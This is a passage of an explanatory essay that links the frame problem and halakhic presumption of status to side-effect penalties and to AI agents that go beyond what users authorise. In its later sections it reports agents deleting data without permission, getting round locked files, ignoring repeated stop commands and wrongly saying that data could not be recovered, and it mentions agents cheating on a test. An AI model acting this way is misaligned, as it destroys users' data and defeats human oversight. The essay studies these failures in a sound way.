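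### The law of inertia as a single rule

Instead of the list, a system could use a general rule that an action leaves a fact as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this rule the law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. The law of inertia has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving a box does not normally change its colour, but it does if the box lands in a pot of paint.

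In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a logic with defaults, rules whose conclusions stand only while nothing contradicts them. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains how programmers later wrote Reiter's rule in answer-set programming, where a computer finds each consistent set of conclusions that a list of rules supports. In a general form, the law of inertia takes one line:

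`holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not ¬holds(F, T+1)`

Here `holds(F, T)` means that fact `F` is true at moment `T`, and `T+1` is the next moment. The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", `¬` means "it is false that", and `not` means "nothing shows that". So a fact is true at the next moment if it is true now and nothing shows that it will be false then.

The two kinds of negation are easy to confuse. If the fact is that a husband overseas is alive, putting `¬` in front of it means that he is dead. Putting `not ¬` in front of it means only that nothing shows he is dead, which is all the agent carrying his bill of divorce had to go on.

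In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. The rule implies that Alice is still in the room. A matching rule for statements that were false implies that Carol is still outside, but it does not apply to Bob, because he has entered. A version of the rule later became part of a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

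The usual justification for the commonsense law of inertia is that most things do not change when something happens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, so switching the refrigerator off changes every particle in the universe. Programmers leave such properties out, but it is hard to state a principle for doing so. Some legal labels are a little like fridgeons. When a priest dies overseas, his Israelite wife loses her right to eat teruma, although nothing has happened to her.

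### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy had another way to express inertia. He treated every change as an abnormality and told the computer to consider only histories with as few abnormalities as possible. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man, whom later writers call Fred. They used four axioms:

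1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, and this is an abnormality.
4. Every fact survives every event unless there is an abnormality.

Everyone expects Fred to die, but two histories satisfy the axioms with a minimum of abnormality:

| History | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
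| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Fred stops being alive |
| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The gun stops being loaded |

Every history has at least one abnormality. If nothing abnormal happens before the shot, the gun is still loaded and the shot kills Fred, which is itself an abnormality. The method discards a history only if another has some but not all of its abnormalities and no new ones. Each of these histories has an abnormality that the other lacks, so the method keeps both, and the computer can conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

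The unintended history comes from reasoning backwards. Facts normally persist, so suppose we first assume that Fred survives the shot. By the third axiom, the gun was then not loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it, though nothing in the story would unload it. The method limits how much changes but does not require a change to have a cause. Avraham's principle that a change of status needs a reason would exclude this history.

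Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in two other logics of the time. They discuss a remedy by Yoav Shoham, which assumes persistence in order of time, so that changes come as late as possible. This favors the intended history, in which the shot kills Fred, over the unintended one, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. They add that this preference might be wrong if several years passed between the wait and the shot, since one could then reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

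The Yale shooting problem made many researchers doubt defaults in general. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had not tested Reiter's own rule. In the answer-set version, the gun stays loaded during the wait because no rule shows otherwise. The rule about shooting also works in only one direction, from a loaded gun to Fred's death, so the program cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun was empty.

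### Stating every cause of change

Another solution avoids defaults altogether. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gives each fact a "successor-state axiom", which states everything that can make the fact true or false:

`F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))`

Here `s` is the situation before an action `a`, and `do(a, s)` is the situation after it. `γ⁺` stands for the conditions under which the action makes the fact `F` true, and `γ⁻` for the conditions under which it makes `F` false. The signs `≡`, `∨` and `∧` mean "exactly when", "or" and "and". So a fact is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

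For the shooting story, the two axioms are:

`Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)`

`Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))`

After the first action the gun is loaded, because the action was loading, and Fred is still alive, because it was not shooting. After the wait the gun is loaded because it was loaded before, and Fred is alive for the same reason as before. At the shot, the gun is loaded and the action is shooting, so the second axiom makes Fred dead. The gun cannot unload itself, because the first axiom lists nothing that could unload it. (In this version it even stays loaded after the shot, as it does in Hanks and McDermott's. A programmer who wants it to fire only once can make shooting a condition that ends `Loaded`.)

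The household robot would need four of these axioms, one for each fact, instead of sixteen. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) accepts that this solves the problem of writing the facts down, but treats reasoning with them as a separate problem. A program that applies 1,000 axioms after each of ten actions makes 10,000 calculations, nearly all of which leave a fact unchanged.

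To save this work, many programs update only the facts that an action is known to change, a method named after the proverb "let sleeping dogs lie". This method can miss indirect effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but a robot that updates only the cup's position will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard.

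Indirect effects are also difficult for methods that list every cause in advance. In the Space Shuttle program, flipping a switch directly changed only the switch, and the other effects followed from rules about how the system worked. Lifschitz says this is why its programmers used the default rule.

### The car that vanished at the last moment

In the shooting story, we know which events took place, but often we know only that something has changed, as when a parked car disappears. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* formalizes the preference for late changes and proves that it handles the gun correctly. At the end, Kautz supposes that he has left his car in the parking lot and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. His method implies that the car was there until the last possible moment before he found out.

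Kautz calls this "clearly an unreasonable inference", because someone could have stolen the car five minutes after he left it. If he parked at time 0 and the theft was equally likely at each of the next 1,000 moments, the chance that it happened at the last one is 1 in 1,000.

The preference works for the gun because causes come before their effects, and the loaded gun helps to cause Fred's death. The possible histories of the car differ only in the date of a single change, so the preference picks a date without evidence. Simply minimising change leaves the date open, which is better here, although it gave the wrong answer for the gun.

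The one-line rule of inertia gives the same wrong answer as Kautz's method if a programmer adds the discovery as a fact. The rule then implies that the car was still there at every moment until time 1000, when the discovery contradicts this. The programmer can avoid this by including theft as an event that may have happened at any moment. The program then returns a separate answer for each possible time of the theft.

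The pool that was full on day 0 and short of water on day 30 has the same structure. The question there was whether a man who immersed on day 10 became pure:

| Approach | When the pool became short | Immersion on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kautz's preference for late change | At the last moment before day 30 | Valid |
| Rabbi Tarfon's first ruling | Presumed full until found short | Valid |
| Minimising change, with no preference about dates | Any time | Undecided |
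| Rabbi Shimon | Unknown | Doubtful |
| The Sages | Treated as short since day 0 | Invalid |

The Sages' ruling puts the change as early as possible, the opposite of Kautz's method, which puts it as late as possible. Neither gives a good estimate of when the change happened. Kautz rejected his result for that reason, but the Sages may not have been trying to estimate a date.

The man's status also makes the case resemble the gun problem. If the pool was still full on day 10, the immersion changed his status, as the shot changes Fred's. If he stayed impure, the pool must already have been short, just as the gun must have become unloaded if Fred survives. Rabbi Akiva reasoned in this second way, from the man's impurity to a defective immersion. He had better grounds for this than there are in the gun problem, because somebody later found the pool short, while nobody finds the gun empty. His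 version also needs fewer changes, since only the pool changed during the thirty days if the immersion failed, but both the pool and the man changed if it worked.

These similarities are structural, and there is no sign that the legal debate influenced the logicians. Kautz cites only other work in AI. He concluded that a program cannot handle persistence properly without a richer theory of causes, and his diagnosis would apply to the legal debate too. The Tosafot offered a small piece of such a theory when they distinguished gradual changes, like the draining of a pool, from sudden ones.

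### Do language models track what has not changed?

A large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, picks up any assumption that things stay as they were from its training, because nobody programs in a rule for it. Researchers test for this assumption by describing a small world and a series of events, then asking the model about the result.

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used three such worlds. In one, three people stand in a line and pairs of them swap places up to ten times. The model must then say whether one person is to the left or right of another, so a guess is right about half the time. Each result comes from 50 series of swaps:

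| System | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, writing out its reasoning | 96% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answering from the starting positions | 100% | 48% | 58% | 52% |

The last row shows a simple baseline that presumes nobody ever moves. After a single swap, it does no better than guessing. Writing out the reasoning helped Llama because it could record each new arrangement and work from the latest one.

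Swaps have no indirect effects, which makes them a fairly easy test. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) included facts that depend on other facts, such as whether a block is clear because nothing is on top of it. GPT-4o averaged about 60 percent across the benchmark's six categories of question. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action did not affect, and sometimes failed to change the state of those it did. It connects these errors to the frame problem. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes a similar connection for systems that predict how a scene will develop. Such a system may show a cup falling smoothly through a solid table.

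Language models do better with more natural stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and language models on short narratives in which characters move objects between places, then asked where one object ended up. When the 48 human participants had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2 percent with one object in one place to 65.0 percent with three objects moving among three places. Two models with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) stayed close to perfect throughout.

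In Pythia, a family of smaller models, accuracy rose with size from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. Accuracy here means how often a model gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one, so the models did not have to write an answer. Replacing ordinary objects with invented words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such objects usually belong. The comparison with people is less striking than it looks, because they had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

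A correct answer also does not show how a model reached it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave a model descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They then trained simple classifiers to read the model's internal activity. From the activity just before the answer, the classifiers could identify the contents of the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy. They could locate objects across all seven boxes less than 30 percent of the time. The model apparently gathers the relevant information when it is asked about a box, rather than keeping a running record of them all.

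The method has a weakness when something is removed. The models mark the object itself as removed, without tying the mark to a particular box. Earlier tests could not reveal this, because each kind of object was in only one box, and removing it everywhere gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new tests of 300 items each and counted how often a model wrongly left the object out:

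| Test | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill, then ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first test, a person might also take the instruction as a slip and assume that the speaker meant Box 3. That explanation doesn't fit the second test, because nothing has happened to the pill in Box 3, and a single frame axiom is enough to conclude that it is still there. When the researchers erased the removal mark inside the model, the missing object came back in 59 to 74 percent of the failures in these two tests, which is good evidence that the mark caused them. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to those models.

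Sometimes a model has no recorded state to preserve. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can retain a value without writing it down, and concluded that they cannot. On this account, a model asked to choose a number silently and then answer questions about it does not choose one. It gives the answers that a person who had chosen a number would probably give.

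Software around a model can keep the record instead. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) applies the law of inertia to harnesses, the programs that connect an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) to its tools. In the paper, a basic fact, such as whether a tool is registered, persists until something changes it. The program must work out a defined fact, such as whether the tool is ready for use, from the basic facts each time. If one described the pool this way, its volume would be a basic fact and its validity a defined one. One could presume that the volume was unchanged, but would have to work out from it whether the pool was still valid.

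## When an AI system is unsure what is wanted, should it leave things as they are?

The law of inertia is about what a system believes, for example that a file is still on the disk. Whether to delete the file is a different question, and it has a separate default. A system that does not know what its user wants leaves things alone, and anyone who favours a change has to give a reason.

The presumption of continuing status in halakha preserves a prohibited status as well as a permitted one, so it is not a rule of doing nothing. It can even support a drastic change. For example, an agent can end a marriage by delivering a bill of divorce on the presumption that the husband is still alive, whereas a rule of doing nothing would prevent the delivery.

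AI researchers came to the question through "side effects", unwanted changes that a system makes while pursuing its goal. Their early work used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If its designers reward only speed, it walks into the vase. They could penalise breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else it should leave intact.

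The remedy is to penalize the agent for changes in general. At each step it receives `r − β × d`, where `r` is the reward for the task, `d` is the distance between the world and some baseline, and `β` sets the weight of the penalty. A complete ban on irreversible changes would go too far, because some tasks require them. With a suitable `β`, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break the vase to save a few seconds.

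### Unchanged compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state, so under two of the three penalties tested for departing from the baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

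One can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this inaction baseline fails when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without them.

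A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline can miss delayed harm. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The researchers correct for this by projecting the effects of both acting and doing nothing into the future.

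They also mention a problem that looking ahead does not solve. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it while driving.

The choice of distance measure `d` also matters. If `d` records only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach all the other possible states.

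### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who introduced the stepwise baseline, measure change by its effect on what else the agent could achieve. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. `Qᵢ(s, a)` is the most reward the agent can expect on goal `i` after taking action `a` in situation `s`, and `∅` is doing nothing:

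`Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|`

`New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)`

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and, if it does nothing, could still earn 10 on one and 6 on the other. Breaking the vase would cut the 10 to 4. The penalty is 6, and dividing by the total of 16 gives 0.375. With `λ` at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the agent loses about 0.25 in reward. It does better to walk round the vase if the detour would lose it less reward than that.

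The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

The full method passed all five of the researchers' tests, while each variant with a different design choice failed at least one. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one test five were enough. But the tests used small grids, and the agent that passed them all had a perfect model of what its actions would do.

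The method also penalizes the agent for reaching its goal. Doing so ends the episode, so the agent can pursue nothing else and loses its entire auxiliary total. This reduces a reward of 1 to `1 − λ`, or 0.33. If `λ` is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

Setting the penalty remains difficult. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some side effects but listed important unsolved problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts `λ` while the system runs, with a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes those are.

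### What an unbroken vase shows

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for caution that does not depend on measuring change. People have usually lived in a place before a robot arrives and arranged it to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle and the vase is intact, she probably took care not to break it.

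Their algorithm simulates how Alice might have acted under different preferences `θ`. It chooses the ones that maximise `p(s₀ | θ)`, the probability of finding the room in its present state `s₀`. They compared it with two penalties:

| Test | Penalty for any change from the start | Relative reachability | Inferring preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in Alice's way | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train | Fail | Pass | Pass |
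| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train that needs batteries, with no instruction to supply them | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the toy train test, the agent with the simplest penalty immediately broke the train to keep it from moving. In the battery test, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so the agents left the remaining battery unused and the train stopped. Shah and colleagues' agent started with the train running and one of the two batteries used up. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and supplied the other battery.

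The last test shows the limit of the argument. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so finding it intact gave the agent no evidence that she cared about it, and the agent broke it. The algorithm also needs a model of how the world works and a set of features that might matter, and the researchers supplied both by hand.

Avraham denies that an earlier status is evidence of what has happened since. Shah and colleagues do treat the present state as evidence of what people want. Their argument is closer to a behavioural presumption, because it relies on how people generally treat things they value.

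### Agents that do more than users ask

Recent studies test language models acting as agents that edit files and send messages. The studies compare what the agent did with what the user authorised, so they don't need to work out what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In one, a user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two such emails. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8 percent of the runs with ambiguous requests they made a change without asking. The rate ranged from 20 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

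Across all tasks, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorised change. Among successful runs the figure was 12.8 percent, but that includes runs on ambiguous tasks, which counted as successful automatically. Excluding ambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding products to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords. In a wider set of tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt spelled out what it could do, but it did so in 17.1 percent of runs without that text. The rate also depended on the product around the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three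 products.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had another AI take the user's place and continue 100 real coding sessions. When this simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Some of the edits changed only comments or documentation, and the average overreach across all the tests was about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

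In another test, the file the agent needed to edit was locked. The models tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, and often described the lock as a fault to repair. A locked file is like the unbroken vase because someone may have locked it on purpose. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing read-only files, two models stopped trying to get past the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

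OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that the GPT-5.6 models go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one incident, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted three others. The card's explanation, as quoted by nocode.tech, is that the models are too eager to finish and read instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This assumption puts the burden of proof on the person who wants things left alone.

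### Why should the change need the reason?

The main argument for requiring a change to be justified is that some changes are irreversible. Turner and colleagues point out that when designers correct a robot's instructions after a mistake, this does not repair the expensive equipment it has already broken. Similarly, an agent can later delete a file it wrongly kept, but it may be unable to recover one it wrongly deleted.

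Suppose that asking the user takes one minute and that restoring a wrongly deleted file takes five hours. Deleting without asking saves time on average only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 300, so an agent that is 99 percent sure should still ask.

The other argument, from Shah and colleagues, is that the present state contains information. A new agent may not know why a file is there, but the person who put it there probably knew.

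If irreversibility is the main concern, a change that is easy to undo should need less justification. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds this into its definition of a side effect. An action has one only if its result differs from that of doing nothing and the agent cannot freely reverse it.

Software can also make more changes reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots the agent can return to. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected their own mistakes. On routine tasks, users had to step in less often than with the usual setup. Such a file system can't undo a message that has already been sent, and in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes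 affected someone outside the workspace.

An agent also has to know which actions it can undo. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory.

### When waiting does harm

Leaving things alone can be the wrong choice, as it was for the toy train that ran out of power. People may also be too forgiving of harm that results from doing nothing. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) mentions research on omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to lesser harm caused by action.

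One reply is that an agent can usually ask, which changes nothing and takes little effort. This works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and many of the models tested did not ask even when told to. It also fails when nobody can answer in time. If a server is overheating at night, waiting may do more harm than a mistaken shutdown, and the agent should take that into account. The Talmud likewise sets aside an earlier status when there is danger, as with the water that a snake may have reached.

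### Is the present state likely to be the best one?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some with reliable power and some with cheaper but less reliable power. About 60 percent of the first group and about 58 percent of the second chose to keep the service they had. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose the other group's service.

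Their reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, the burden of proof shifts to them to explain why the present value is the best one nearby. Most possible values are not the best ones nearby, so without a good explanation one should suspect bias.

Suppose a company keeps its backups for 30 days, and an agent treats both 20 and 40 as changes for the worse. An administrator may have chosen 30 after weighing storage costs against the risk of losing data, which would justify the agent's view. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar justification for the size of the human heart, which evolution may have set about right. But if 30 is just the software's default, the setting doesn't reflect any such weighing.

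Bostrom and Ord accept other reasons for leaving things as they are. The burden of switching may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. Risk is a reason only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, since uncertainty alone does not favour avoiding change.

The paper's test concerns whether a change would have good consequences and sets aside other moral constraints. An agent could therefore agree that 40 days would be better and recommend the change without making it, because the decision belongs to the administrator.

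### When the world moves anyway

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would raise intelligence above its present level. Preventing that rise would require adding more poison, which they consider absurd. Preserving a state can therefore require interfering.

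An AI agent can face the same choice. Suppose a user asks it to find out why a program crashed last week, and a scheduled job will delete last week's logs tonight. The agent can save the logs only by pausing the job, which nobody asked it to do. The argument from irreversibility favours pausing, because the user can restart the job tomorrow but cannot recover the logs. If the user isn't there to ask, a rule against unrequested changes would favour letting the job run.

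Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by deciding in advance what counts as doing nothing. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline, though they say such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* lets a contract specify the neutral action.

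Halakha avoids part of the problem because its presumption starts from the last known status, not from a prediction of what would happen if nobody acted. But applying the presumption still requires knowing how things normally change. In the case of the girl who was due to mature that day, Rav refused to presume that her body was unchanged. By the same reasoning, an agent should not assume that the logs will still be there in the morning.

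## Should an AI agent presume that a permission or instruction still holds?

An AI agent often acts on instructions it received some time ago. Suppose that on Monday a user who is short of disk space tells an agent it may delete files in a folder called `scratch`. The agent deletes some of them and moves on to other work. On Thursday the disk fills up again. Nobody has withdrawn the permission, but the folder now also holds twelve files from someone's new project.

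Several facts bear on whether the agent may delete the new files:

| Fact | Favours deleting | Favours asking first |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words on Monday | "Keep this folder clear from now on" | "Clear out this folder" |
| What the user has said since | Nothing, and the agent has the whole conversation | Something about the project, or the agent's record has gaps |
| Where the new files came from | A program that writes temporary files | The user or a colleague |
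| Copies | This morning's backup includes them | There are none |
| The cost of waiting | A server will crash tonight | Nothing is urgent |
| Whether the user can answer | Nobody is available | The user is online |

The presumption of continuing status helps only with the second row. The agent can presume that the user has not withdrawn the permission since Monday, but this does not settle whether the permission ever covered files that did not yet exist. That doubt is about what the user's words meant, and *Mishneh LaMelekh* refused to apply the presumption to a similar doubt, about what the law is.

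### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers what the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause. The scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If Monday's scope expired on Monday night, the agent has to ask on Thursday, regardless of what is in the folder. If the scope runs until Friday, the agent must still keep irreversible side effects to a minimum. In the document's example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the model suggests archiving them so the user can recover them.

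The *Model Spec* treats the meaning of a conversation differently from the authority to act. It says that when a model cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming the earlier context still matters, taking into account how much time has passed. This is close to a presumption of continuing status, except that it weakens with time. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

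Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. It also asks Claude to check important approvals against other available information.

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives more specific rules for "auto mode", now the usual starting mode, in which a second model called a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. An approval given in conversation covers one destructive action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. A boundary such as "don't push" (meaning don't upload the changes) lasts until the user lifts it. If the user said to wait for a review, the boundary remains even if the agent judges that the review has happened.

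Other approvals have fixed limits. Anthropic saves some as rules, which the software enforces whatever the model does. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes approvals for apps such as email, and the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), describes a wallet for purchases. Snowflake's *Permission modes* covers an agent that works with databases.

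| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a shell command | That command, in all future sessions in the same project |
| Claude Code, file edits | Edits until the session ends |
| ChatGPT apps, "allow once" | The current action |
| ChatGPT apps, "always allow" | Future actions on one personal account, except those that need extra safety review |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The card stays saved, but the user approves each purchase |
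| Snowflake, a single approval | The exact statement shown, so a different target needs a new approval |

None of these limits depends on whether the thing the user gave permission for has changed. If a user saves a rule on Monday that allows `rm scratch/*`, a command that deletes the files in the `scratch` folder, the rule still allows it on Thursday, even if the folder now holds different files.

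Without such a rule, Claude Code's classifier may protect the project. By default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. This would cover the twelve files if the agent started a new session on Thursday, but not if the session has been running since Monday, because the files would then be newer than the session. Another safeguard may help in that case, because before some destructive commands the software checks for work not yet committed to the project's history and reports it to the classifier.

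Claude Code also suspends some permissions when circumstances change. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops rules that would let the agent run almost any command, and it restores them when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic says many users set these rules for convenience while they were approving actions by hand. Keeping the rules in auto mode would let the most dangerous commands run without being checked by the classifier.

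### Two agents that did not wait

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from the coding company Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. On the ninth day of the trial, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database, according to Tom's Hardware. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to screenshots Lemkin posted (quoted in SFist, 2025).

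Nothing in these accounts suggests that the freeze had expired or that the agent had lost the instruction. A presumption that the freeze still held would have been correct, but the agent did not act on it. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. So an agent may also need to check its beliefs about what can be reversed.

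The second case does involve a lost instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She wrote in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, that she had told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting mail without her approval.

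Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software around the model replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. She said her instruction was lost at this step. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the agent carried on when she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., as her screenshots show. She finally ran to the computer to stop it. In a later post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had previously removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

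### How often do instructions disappear?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned Yue's case into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In each of 100 sessions, they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told to. No agent deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, they sent a neutral message such as "continue", and agents deleted emails in 30 sessions.

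Agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8 percent) where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37 percent) where it did not. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one session the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so repeating the instruction may not always correct the summary's errors.

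Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. That may overstate the problem, because many of the test conversations consisted of unrelated material joined together. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions, and found that the next summary kept 81 percent. The losses were uneven:

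| Kind of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. Compaction may therefore leave the agent with its goal but without some of the limits on how to pursue it.

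The losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program while following three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they started.

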